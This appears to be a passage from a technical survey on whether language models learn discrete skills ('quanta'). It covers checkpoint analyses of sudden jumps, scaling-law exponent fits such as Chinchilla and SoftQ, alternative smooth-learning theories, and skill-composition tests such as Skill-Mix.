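### What changes inside a model when it improves suddenly

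Researchers can look for the cause of a jump by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. They counted a skill as learned when the correct token became the model's most likely prediction. In one task, a sequence of numbers starts to repeat and the model has to continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds.

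The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run. The plateau may be partly an effect of plotting probability instead of loss, because a rise from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred would reduce the loss by 6.6 bits but still look flat on a scale from 0 to 1.

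They then looked for the cause in the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model takes information from. They ran the last checkpoint before the jump, but forced some of its heads to attend to the same positions as in the next checkpoint. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement. In the repetition task, one head had learned to attend to the preceding token and another to the token to copy. These are the two parts of the induction circuit, and neither head had shown a clear attention pattern before the jump.

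The experiment is stronger evidence than a loss curve because Baherwani and colleagues changed the model and observed the effect. But they tested only four hand-picked tasks, all of which depend on finding the right earlier words. The skill was also spread over several heads. Minniti and colleagues point out that a sudden improvement on a task could come from one reusable computation or from several that a network acquires partly or jointly. A jump in performance on the repetition task could therefore mean that the model learned one quantum, or that two quanta first worked together.

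A synthetic task shows how much the number of steps depends on the network. Each of 16 output bits is the parity of three of the 16 input bits, so a transformer has to learn 16 separate sets of positions. A single-layer transformer learned them one at a time, and its loss fell in a series of sudden drops whose order and timing varied with the random seed. Baherwani and colleagues then biased the attention heads towards the correct positions, without changing the functions the model had to compute. The model now learned the whole task almost immediately and in one step, with a loss curve that resembled one of the earlier drops.

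The plateaus therefore came from the search for the right positions. This agrees with the finding on sparse parity that progress during a plateau can be steady but hidden. It also means that the number of steps in a loss curve is not a reliable count of the skills in a task.

Minniti and colleagues separate two assumptions the theory needs, that a network acquires a quantum all at once and that each input either requires the quantum or does not. Training curves are evidence only about the first, so even a perfectly sharp transition would leave the second untested. A model could learn a skill suddenly and then use it heavily on one token, slightly on another and hardly at all on a third, in which case there would be no definite set of tokens that require the skill.

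### Breakthroughs within a smooth loss curve

The explanation of gradual curves as sums of hidden steps would be much more convincing if someone could separate the steps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* attempts this with POLCA, the clustering method that recovered the skill of carrying in addition. Between two checkpoints, the parameters move a certain distance along each of many directions. The contribution of one direction to the change in a token's loss is approximately

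(slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

with a correction for curvature. Suppose the parameters move 0.1 along one direction, where a token's slope is −4, and 0.05 along another, where its slope is 2. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.4 and the second raises it by 0.1. An ordinary loss curve shows only the total, a fall of 0.3.

POLCA uses the directions in which the loss over the training data curves most strongly at successive checkpoints. It adds up each token's contributions along each direction over time, then clusters the resulting curves. The next table compares POLCA with three alternatives on the addition task, including LCA, an older method that uses individual parameters as the directions.

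| What the method clusters | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by parameter (LCA) | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by POLCA's directions | 97% | 36% |

The mean loss had levelled off by step 1,000, so a third of POLCA's clusters have a late breakthrough that the total loss does not show. However, the paper defines a breakthrough as the moment when a curve bends most strongly, and even a very gentle curve has one. The last column is evidence that different groups of tokens improve at different times, but it does not measure how abruptly they improve.

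The same method also found late changes in a three-layer model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, whereas clusters based on the ordinary loss had breakthroughs only very early in training. Of the 26 directions that lowered the average loss, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The automatic labels used the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it, so they were bound to favour grammatical descriptions.

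The loss fell on some clusters and rose on others. Along one direction, it fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose by a smaller amount on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. In the Quantization Model, a new quantum improves predictions where it applies and doesn't affect other tokens. Here the model seems to have been shifting between two readings of the same construction, which improves some predictions and worsens others.

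The separated curves are also harder to interpret because opposite movements can cancel. A perfectly smooth curve can be split into two parts, with a sharp fall along one direction and a matching rise along another. The sharp changes therefore depend partly on the choice of directions, which the paper calls an open question. Independent evidence has to come from what the clusters contain, as with the recovery of carrying.

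### A common order of learning

QH2 predicts that different networks learn the same skills in roughly the same order, whether or not each skill appears sharply. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which adds that the order reflects how skills build on each other.

In one study, researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They followed ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training, and noted when each model first exceeded 80 percent accuracy on each task. The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about what a word refers to. They then learned to change between upper and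 lower case, then to produce grammatical forms, and then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge.

In all 45 pairs of models, the two models learned the skills in a similar order. The rank correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, even though Amber learned mostly from natural language and Crystal from much more code. So the timing of a particular skill can vary with the seed, but the broad order from copying to translation seems stable.

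The agreement depends on the 80 percent threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead measured how long a model took to reach a given fraction of its own best accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest that a relative threshold is misleading for weak models, since a model whose best accuracy is 10 percent reaches half of its best at 5 percent. Tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place, so some of the agreement between models is about which tasks are too hard for them.

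The order in which models learn skills is also not enough to establish what causes that order. The Quantization Model attributes it to how often each skill is useful, but copying may come first because it is easy. A skill that is both common and easy would come early under either explanation.

In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. A fixed threshold would produce much of this pattern by itself, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it appears that models assemble complex skills from simpler ones. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the chain right only 72 percent of the time, so both components pass the 80 percent mark before the composite does. A model that learned everything gradually would show the same order, for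 the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, without using any measurements of that task during training. They averaged a model's internal activations while it performed each task, and assumed that tasks with similar averages have similar learning curves. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 percent of the variance, depending on the model. When the predictions used only the simple tasks, the average error rose by 0.135, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1. The composite tasks evidently have something in common that their components lack, perhaps because chaining two operations is a separate skill.

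Like QH2, these results concern the order in which models learn skills, and they leave open how abruptly models learn each one. With about 20 checkpoints for each model, a skill that appeared instantly could look the same as one that developed over billions of tokens.

### What would settle the question?

Michaud now distinguishes a "weak quanta hypothesis" from the strong one, which holds that everything a network learns is discrete. He and his colleagues had already called that their "riskiest assumption". The weak hypothesis fits the evidence better, and it doesn't require every gradual curve to be a sum of hidden steps. Several skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence or using the multiple-choice format, seem to be present in some runs and absent in others, but nobody has shown anything similar for the great majority of tokens.

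Michaud also admits that no clean experiment could now falsify the strong hypothesis, because its defenders can explain almost any result. They can say that a curve is smooth because the token is polygenic, or that a drop vanishes under another seed because the model trained with that seed failed to learn the quantum. If two models learn skills in a different order, they can say that one skill depended on another or that the optimizer interfered. Each explanation is plausible in some cases, and there is evidence for all of them in small networks.

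A decisive test would first need a definition of "abrupt" that specifies how gradual a transition can be before it counts against discreteness. Transitions are somewhat gradual even in the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, which treats skills as separate by construction. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, their formula implies that it takes nearly twice as much training time to reach 90 percent of that strength as to reach 10 percent.

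The test would also need many seeds at closely spaced model sizes, frequent checkpoints, and a continuous measure such as the loss on each token. The tokens would have to be sampled at random, since curves chosen for their sharpness are bound to include some that look sharp by chance. Researchers would then compare the full distribution of losses across seeds. Two separate groups of runs with almost nothing in between would support discrete learning, even if the average improved smoothly.

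Polygenic tokens need a further test because their loss curves can look smooth in every run. Researchers could use one set of training runs to list proposed quanta, the tokens that need each one, and how much each should reduce the loss on those tokens. In new runs, the loss on all the tokens listed for a quantum should fall together by about the predicted amount. Transferring the relevant mechanism into an earlier checkpoint, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns, should produce the same fall on those tokens and leave the loss on others unchanged.

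Finally, researchers would have to compare the list's predictions with those of a smooth learning model that has the same number of adjustable parameters. If the smooth model predicted the new runs better for most tokens, the strong hypothesis would be false in the only testable sense.

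## Do measured scaling laws favour discrete skills over other explanations?

The strong hypothesis is hard to test token by token, but the Quantization Model also predicts how two scaling exponents of the mean loss are related. If the exponent for parameters is α_N, the exponent for data should be α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), which is always smaller. Researchers have measured both exponents for many networks, so anyone can check this prediction without identifying any quanta.

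### Predicted and measured exponents

The best-known measurements come from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models for a study published in 2022. Their formula, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they built, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the irreducible loss, and A and B are constants. They reported α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28, fairly close to the 0.25 that the Quantization Model predicts for data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, found problems with these estimates and fitted the formula again. The new exponents were 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The prediction for data is now 0.26, and the measured data exponent is slightly larger than the parameter exponent, which the simple model does not allow.

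Two other sets of measurements miss the prediction, in opposite directions. Kaplan and colleagues found a data exponent of 0.095 in 2020, which is too high. Michaud and colleagues measured how the Pythia models' loss fell over training steps, which should have the same exponent as data, and found exponents that were too low.

| Measurement | Parameter exponent | Predicted data or step exponent | Measured data or step exponent |
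|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Pythia (training steps) | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The parameter exponents differ by more than a factor of four. Yizhou Liu points out in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that early fits implicitly set the irreducible loss to zero, which biases the exponents. The Chinchilla fits estimate the irreducible loss, so they are a better test of a theory about the reducible loss.

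In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict their model. They noted that the Chinchilla values were slightly closer to their prediction than to α_D = α_N, which several other theories predict. The refit of the Chinchilla data reverses this, since its α_D of 0.37 is much closer to its α_N of 0.35 than to the 0.26 that their model predicts.

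The exponents also determine how a developer should divide a computing budget between model size and data. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, and under the Chinchilla law, loss is lowest for a given budget when D grows as N^(α_N/α_D). In the Quantization Model this ratio is 1 + α, so with α = 0.35, a model twice as large should have about 2.5 times as much data. The original fit gives 2.3 times and the refit 1.9 times. Hoffmann and colleagues' other estimates suggested doubling the data whenever the model doubles. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their refit agrees with those estimates.

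### What does the mismatch refute?

The refit counts against the simple Quantization Model as a whole, but the model's prediction rests on several assumptions besides the three conjectures. One is that every quantum needs the same capacity. If the k-th quantum instead needs capacity proportional to k^δ, α = 0.59 and δ = 0.68 give both refitted exponents. The thousandth quantum would then need about a hundred times as much capacity as the first. But δ is an extra adjustable parameter, which lets the theory match many pairs of exponents.

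The Chinchilla models saw their training text only once, so more data also meant more training steps. The refit therefore tests the assumption that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, not the assumption that a quantum needs some minimum number of examples. The Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another, predicts the same exponent for steps as for parameters. The measured exponents are close, at 0.37 for data and 0.35 for parameters. This model also treats skills as separate, so the refit does not count against QH1.

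A match between the measured exponents and the formulas would not have been strong evidence for discrete skills either. The measured exponents differed from the formulas' predictions even on multitask sparse parity, where the skills are separate, and a gradual learner can have exactly the exponents that the Quantization Model predicts, as kernel regression shows below.

### From a hard bottleneck to a joint law

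Together, the separate derivations for parameters and data imply a hard bottleneck. A network learns as many quanta as it has room for or as many as its data allows, whichever is smaller. If it has room for 1,000 quanta but only enough data for 800, it learns 800, and doubling its size would not let it learn more.

Developers of real networks can trade network size against training data over a wide range. The theory could accommodate this if the two limits affected each other, for example if a network with spare capacity needed fewer examples to learn a skill.

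In an essay of 2026, Michaud suggested a joint law that softens the bottleneck. Let n_N be the number of quanta that the parameters allow and n_D the number that the data allow. The number learned, n, is then given by

1/n = 1/n_N + 1/n_D

Since n_N is proportional to N and n_D to D^(1/(1+α)), the loss is

L = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

This is called the Quanta law. When one resource is plentiful, its term vanishes, leaving the original power law for the other. In the example above, the network would learn roughly 444 quanta, and doubling its size would raise the number to roughly 571. The rule for combining the two limits is a convenient interpolation and does not follow from QH1 to QH3.

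### Fitting the joint laws

Xu, Wu and colleagues compared the Quanta law with its alternatives in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens of web text. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters that reduces overfitting) and number of passes over the text. The chosen models used 16 to 64 passes. The Quantization Model's data exponent was derived for this kind of repeated training, so these experiments test it more directly than the Chinchilla models do.

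The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for parameters and data, so extra data should reduce the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Fitted to the 20 results, it implies that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.35 nats at every size. The actual reduction grew with model size. Xu and colleagues proposed a law called SoftQ that allows for this, and its fitted formula gives a reduction of about 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest.

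SoftQ adds to the Quanta law a number ρ that sets how sharp the bottleneck is:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

This is the Quanta law when ρ = 1, and it approaches the hard bottleneck as ρ grows. Suppose the parameters and the data would each allow 1,000 quanta. A hard bottleneck gives 1,000 learned quanta, the Quanta law gives 500, and ρ = 0.80, the value fitted to the 20 results, gives about 420.

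Xu and colleagues fitted each law to all 20 results, and then to the 15 with at most 300 million tokens to see how well it predicted the other five. They also fitted the laws to Kim and colleagues' published results for models trained on text from the same collection. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in nats for each law, including one by Muennighoff and colleagues that extends the Chinchilla law by giving repeated text and excess parameters less and less value.

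| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Predicting 400 million tokens | Kim and colleagues' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has fewer constants than the Chinchilla law and about half its error. SoftQ has as many constants as the Chinchilla law and an even lower error than the Quanta law, including on data it was not fitted to. These results are good evidence that the effects of parameters and data are coupled when text is scarce, at least for small models.

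It is much weaker evidence for skills. Kaplan and colleagues had already proposed a coupled law in 2020 without assuming any:

L = ((N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D)^(α_D)

where N_c and D_c are constants. SoftQ takes exactly this form when E = 0 and ρ = 1 + α. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, couple the resources in a different way. Their law distinguishes the number of unique examples, D, from the total number seen during training, T:

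L = E + (L_0 − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

Here L_0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the other letters are fitted constants. The last term grows when a network is too large for its data, so the law can describe overfitting. This law does not assume discrete skills either.

SoftQ fixes its data exponent at α/(1+α), a relation specific to the Quantization Model. Testing that relation would require comparing SoftQ with an equally flexible coupled law whose data exponent is free. Xu and colleagues compared SoftQ only with the Quanta law, which fixes the exponent in the same way, and with the Chinchilla and Muennighoff laws, which combine the resources differently.

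The fitted constants are also a problem for the skills interpretation. According to QH3, α describes how often each skill is useful in the text, so similar text should give similar values. SoftQ gives α = 0.14 for Xu and colleagues' models and 0.59 for Kim and colleagues'. In the first case, the hundredth quantum would be useful about 1/190 as often as the first, and in the second, about 1/1,500 as often. ρ also changes, from 0.80 to 1.45.

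Part of the reason is that a small set of results cannot determine both the exponent and the irreducible loss. A slowly falling curve with a low floor can look much like a steeper one with a high floor. For Xu and colleagues' models, SoftQ estimates an irreducible loss of 0.31 nats. A perfect predictor would then give the correct token a typical probability of about 74 percent, which seems implausibly high for web text. For Kim and colleagues' models, the estimate is 2.44 nats, or a probability of about 9 percent. SoftQ can therefore predict loss well even if we can infer little from its α about the frequency of anything.

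### Approximating a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan, and later Bahri and colleagues, explained scaling laws without assuming discrete skills. They assumed that the data lie near a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the raw input, and that the network approximates a smooth function on it.

Suppose that the manifold has d dimensions and that a network with N parameters can divide it into about N regions. The width of each region is then proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a straight-line approximation in each region, its error is proportional to the square of the width. Near its minimum, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so

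L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

A parameter exponent of 0.35 would correspond to about 11 dimensions, and one of 0.083 to about 48. Adding data can have the same effect as adding parameters, because with more examples the nearest one is closer. In the simplest case, the parameter and data exponents are equal, which matches the Chinchilla refit better than the Quantization Model does.

This is the alternative picture Michaud mentioned, in which a larger network represents the same function at a finer resolution. One can test it by estimating the dimension d independently of the loss curve, as Sharma and Kaplan tried to do from networks' internal activations, but d is hard to estimate when it is large.

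### Learning a list of patterns gradually

Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. What it learns is a sum of eigenmodes, independent patterns that each have an eigenvalue. In 2020 Bordelon and colleagues worked out how the error on each eigenmode falls as the number of examples grows, and showed that it learns modes with larger eigenvalues from fewer examples.

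Training time shows the similarity to quanta most clearly. Consider a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, with eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2 and so on. If every mode matters equally to the answer apart from its eigenvalue, the loss after time t is proportional to

λ_1 e^(−2ηλ_1 t) + λ_2 e^(−2ηλ_2 t) + λ_3 e^(−2ηλ_3 t) + …

where η is the learning rate. Let the eigenvalues follow the same power law as the use frequencies in QH3, λ_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)). After time t the model has mostly learned the modes up to a rank proportional to t^(1/(α+1)), so the remaining loss falls as t^(−α/(α+1)). A model with room for only the first N modes is left with a loss proportional to N^(−α). These are exactly the exponents of the Quantization Model.

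The error on each mode, however, starts to fall at once, with no plateau first, and then falls ever more slowly. Removing 90 percent of it takes about 22 times as long as removing 10 percent. So even if measured exponents matched the Quantization Model perfectly, that would not show that networks learn anything abruptly.

Eigenmodes form a ranked list of parts, like the Q Sequence, but they need not resemble skills. A mode can spread over all the data, contributing positively on some inputs and negatively on others, so it does not pick out a set of inputs that belong together.

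### Clusters and continuous data from one process

Brill's *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* (2024) connects the manifold theory with quanta. It uses percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when neighbouring points are joined at random. When there are few connections, the points form many separate clusters. As connections are added, one cluster eventually spans the whole system. Near this transition, there are clusters of all sizes, and their sizes follow a power law.

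The theory has two cases when applied to data. In the first, most of the data lie on one low-dimensional manifold, and scaling comes from approximating a function on it. In the second, the data fall into discrete clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and a network can learn these one after another, like quanta. The second case would explain the power law in QH3, which is only an assumption in the Quantization Model.

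If this is right, whether skills are discrete depends on the structure of the data, and language could be closer to either case. A power law in the mean loss would not distinguish between them, because both produce one.

### Too many features for the space available

In 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore developed a superposition account of scaling, which explains it by the geometry of a network's internal representations. Ziming Liu had also worked on the original Quantization Model.

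A language model represents properties of the text, called features, as directions in its activations. Its width m is the number of activations at each position. In superposition, a model represents many more than m features, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular and each feature interferes slightly with the others. The average squared cosine similarity between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so the part of the loss that comes from interference should halve when the width doubles.

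Liu combines this with two further effects. Layers mostly refine the same estimate and average out errors, so another part of the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. The third effect comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When the next token is nearly certain, the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves, and Liu's theory predicts that this part of the loss falls with training time to the power −1/3. A large transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If m and ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so both 1/m and 1/ℓ become N^(−1/3). In training that uses each text once, time is roughly proportional to data, which gives

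L ≈ E + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

for some constants c_N and c_D. The predicted exponents of 0.33 are close to the refitted 0.35 and 0.37, and the theory gives them without first measuring one of them.

Liu also fitted separate exponents for width, depth and data to about 200 of the Chinchilla models, chosen for their low loss. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width and depth exponents agree with the theory. The data exponent is about three standard errors below the predicted one third, but that prediction is for training time, which is only approximately proportional to data. Liu acknowledges that adding the three terms together is a heuristic, since the effects may interact.

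On this account, a larger model represents features that smaller models already have, but with less interference, so its predictions should improve a little on very many tokens at once. That fits the gradual improvement seen on most tokens without assuming hidden steps, but it does not by itself explain why some training runs learn a skill and others fail to.

Changing the training data could distinguish superposition from the Quantization Model. If researchers made rare skills rarer, the Quantization Model predicts a steeper curve, whereas Liu expects the exponents to stay about the same over a range of data distributions. Researchers could also change a network's shape, because the simple Quantization Model depends only on the number of parameters. The shapes would have to be extreme, since Liu estimates that the best ratio of width to depth is about 70 and that any ratio from 30 to 180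 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 percent.

### Power laws in the text itself

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives the data exponent from the statistics of language, in three steps:

1. **From Zipf's law to Heaps' law.** Suppose that the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. The number of different items in a text of t tokens then grows as t^β, with β = 1/a.
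2. **From Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis.** Each new item brings some information that was not predictable before. The total information in the text is therefore ht, where h is the irreducible rate per token, plus an extra part that grows as t^β.
3. **From Hilberg's hypothesis to neural scaling.** Divided by the number of tokens, the extra part shrinks as t^(β−1). A model trained on t tokens should have a reducible loss of about this size, so the data exponent is 1 − β.

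With a = α + 1, as in QH3, the data exponent is α/(α+1), the same as in the Quantization Model. Dębowski illustrates the derivation with an artificial source in which each token contains a number k and a bit that is fixed for that k. The bit is unpredictable the first time k appears and known afterwards. Hutter's memorising learner faces the same situation, and Dębowski regards the Quantization Model as an interpretation of the same process.

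An advantage of this approach is that one can estimate β from text without training a neural network. Compression experiments on texts in many languages give β ≈ 0.8, which implies a data exponent of 0.20 and, by the Quantization Model's formula, a parameter exponent of 0.25. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, while the Chinchilla refit gives 0.37 and 0.35. The predictions lie between the two sets of measurements and match neither. Dębowski concludes that theories of this kind probably cannot explain all the variation among measured exponents.

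Only the first two steps involve separate items. An argument that starts from Hilberg's hypothesis needs only a rate at which text becomes more predictable, whatever the cause. Dębowski says that Cagnetta and colleagues also start from this hypothesis and add the assumption that correlations between tokens weaken as a power of the distance between them. A model with more data could then improve by detecting weaker correlations with more distant words, without acquiring distinct skills.

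### Can a power law reveal the units beneath it?

A measured curve excludes some combinations of assumptions. For example, if networks learn separate skills, a small exponent requires a long tail of rare ones, as in Hutter's model. But this inference depends on the skills being separate, because interference between features can produce a power law even when feature frequencies are distributed quite differently.

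Even if the Quantization Hypothesis is true, the exponent provides little information about individual quanta. It gives at most the rate at which their frequencies decline, and that rate is uncertain. The expected slope for QDG cluster sizes is about −1.35 based on the Chinchilla exponents and −1.08 based on Pythia, and the measured slope is too uncertain to rule out either.

We also cannot infer the size of a quantum from the loss curve. Suppose we split every quantum into two, each useful half as often and taking up half the capacity. The frequencies would still follow a power law with the same exponent, and a network of a given size would still cover the same share of the text, so the loss curve for parameters would not change. The curve for data would keep its slope but could shift sideways. We couldn't recognise that shift, because nobody knows how many examples a network needs to learn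 a quantum. The scaling law would therefore be the same whether continuing a track list and continuing the numbered arguments in a court opinion were one quantum or two.

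## How do other theories divide ability into skills?

A loss curve cannot show where one quantum ends and the next begins, so researchers need another way to divide ability into skills. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in a model's gradients. Other researchers define skills by what a text requires of its reader, by groups of training data, or by how test scores vary across many models.

### Skills that a text requires

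Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from a skill graph, which links each piece of text to the skills required to understand it. They assume only that the skills exist and that there are far fewer of them than pieces of text, so they don't need to identify the skills.

To define understanding, they imagine adding multiple-choice questions to each text. Their example is a sentence by Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The question is who feared violence. To answer it, a reader must work out what "they" refers to, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. A person is certain of the answer, so the question has no irreducible loss. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, all of which a better model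 could remove.

A model's competence on a skill is the fraction of texts requiring that skill whose questions it answers correctly. Competence can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas a network has either learned a quantum or not. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, because the error can't be traced to a particular skill.

### From lower loss to combinations of skills

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 percent of all texts. If all skills are equally common, the average error rate across skills is also 10 percent. But if all the mistakes fell on one fifth of the skills, the error rate on those skills would be 50 percent.

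Arora and Goyal limit this concentration by assuming that each text requires k skills drawn at random. Every mistake then counts against k unrelated skills. Let θ be the fraction of texts with mistakes. Their theorem guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

k × θ × D > H(θ)

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) and D = βα log β + (1 − βα) log((1 − βα)/(1 − α)). H(θ) reflects how many different sets of texts the mistakes could fall on. The left side reflects how unlikely it is that any one of these sets involves the same few skills so often. When the left side is larger, almost no random graph contains such a set.

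With θ at 10 percent, the formula gives these guarantees for the best 80 percent of skills:

| Skills required by each text | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| Any number, without random mixing | 50% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 24% |

The guarantee improves with the number of skills per text. Arora and Goyal therefore predict that, at the same loss, complex text is better for learning skills than simple text.

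The argument for combinations uses the same formula. Suppose developers train a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much data. Under the original Chinchilla law, its reducible loss is roughly half as large, so it makes mistakes on about 5 percent of texts. If the texts are joined at random in twos, at most 10 percent of the joined texts contain a mistake. If each original text required 8 skills, each joined text requires 16, which can be treated as 8 random pairs. The numbers are the same as those for single skills, so at least 80 percent of the pairs have an error rate of at most 31 percent.

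Another tenfold increase gives the same guarantee for groups of four skills, and a third tenfold increase extends it to groups of eight. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at most of 10,000 individual skills, so a larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most groups of eight. There are more than 10^27 such groups, too many for the training text to contain, so the model must be competent at combinations it has never seen.

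This guarantee does not imply that the model can combine skills, because the two skills in a pair may come from different halves of a joined text. The model could then answer all the questions without using the skills together.

The theory also requires the loss on the added questions to track the reducible loss on ordinary text. Arora and Goyal prove that suitable questions exist, but the questions in their proof are artificial, each asking which of two lists contains the next word. Random mixing is also a strong assumption, because some skills regularly occur together in real text. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as finance and science, but cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within each.

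Like QH2, the theory predicts that models become competent at common skills sooner than at rare ones. It doesn't require sudden learning, and Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is a more accurate term for what happens on most tasks. A later extension, *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), arranges skills in levels, and a model needs certain basic skills before it can acquire advanced ones.

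### Can models combine skills on request?

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test. They chose 101 language skills from textbooks and Wikipedia, along with 100 fairly rare topics. Each prompt asks a model for a short text that illustrates k randomly chosen skills and is about a randomly chosen topic. One prompt asks for at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). Another model grades the text. Full marks require every skill, the right topic, coherent text and no more than k − 1 sentences.

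The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a model earned full marks from GPT-4, counting the best of three attempts.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |

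The stronger models of 2023 could combine more skills, as the theory predicts. The results don't test the prediction that the number of skills a model can combine doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. The largest LLaMA-2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but all three were trained on the same data, and the prediction assumes that the data grow too. The models were also tested on writing texts to order, whereas the theory is about answering questions on texts.

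The scores depend heavily on the grader. When LLaMA-2-70B graded its own texts, it gave full marks on 90 percent of the two-skill prompts, while GPT-4 gave full marks on 28 percent. Human grading did not clearly solve the problem, because five researchers disagreed with one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

Yu and colleagues also estimated whether GPT-4 could have copied its combinations of skills from training text. They used a stricter version of the test, which left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that GPT-4's answer mentioned by name. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 percent of the five-skill prompts and 8 percent of the six-skill prompts. They calculated from the frequencies of skills and topics in a public text collection that the training text could contain at most about 7 percent of the five-skill combinations and 0.1 percent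 of the six-skill ones. More than a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, must therefore have been new combinations. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently and that the public collection resembles GPT-4's undisclosed training data.

A model may know the individual skills and still fail to combine them. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned smaller models on Skill-Mix texts that GPT-4 had written. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then tested combinations of other skills, such as logic and physical reasoning, which the models had seen only in single-skill texts. These are the percentages of full marks for LLaMA-2-13B:

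| Texts used for fine-tuning | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| One skill each | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 |
| One or two skills each | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| One to three skills each | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 |

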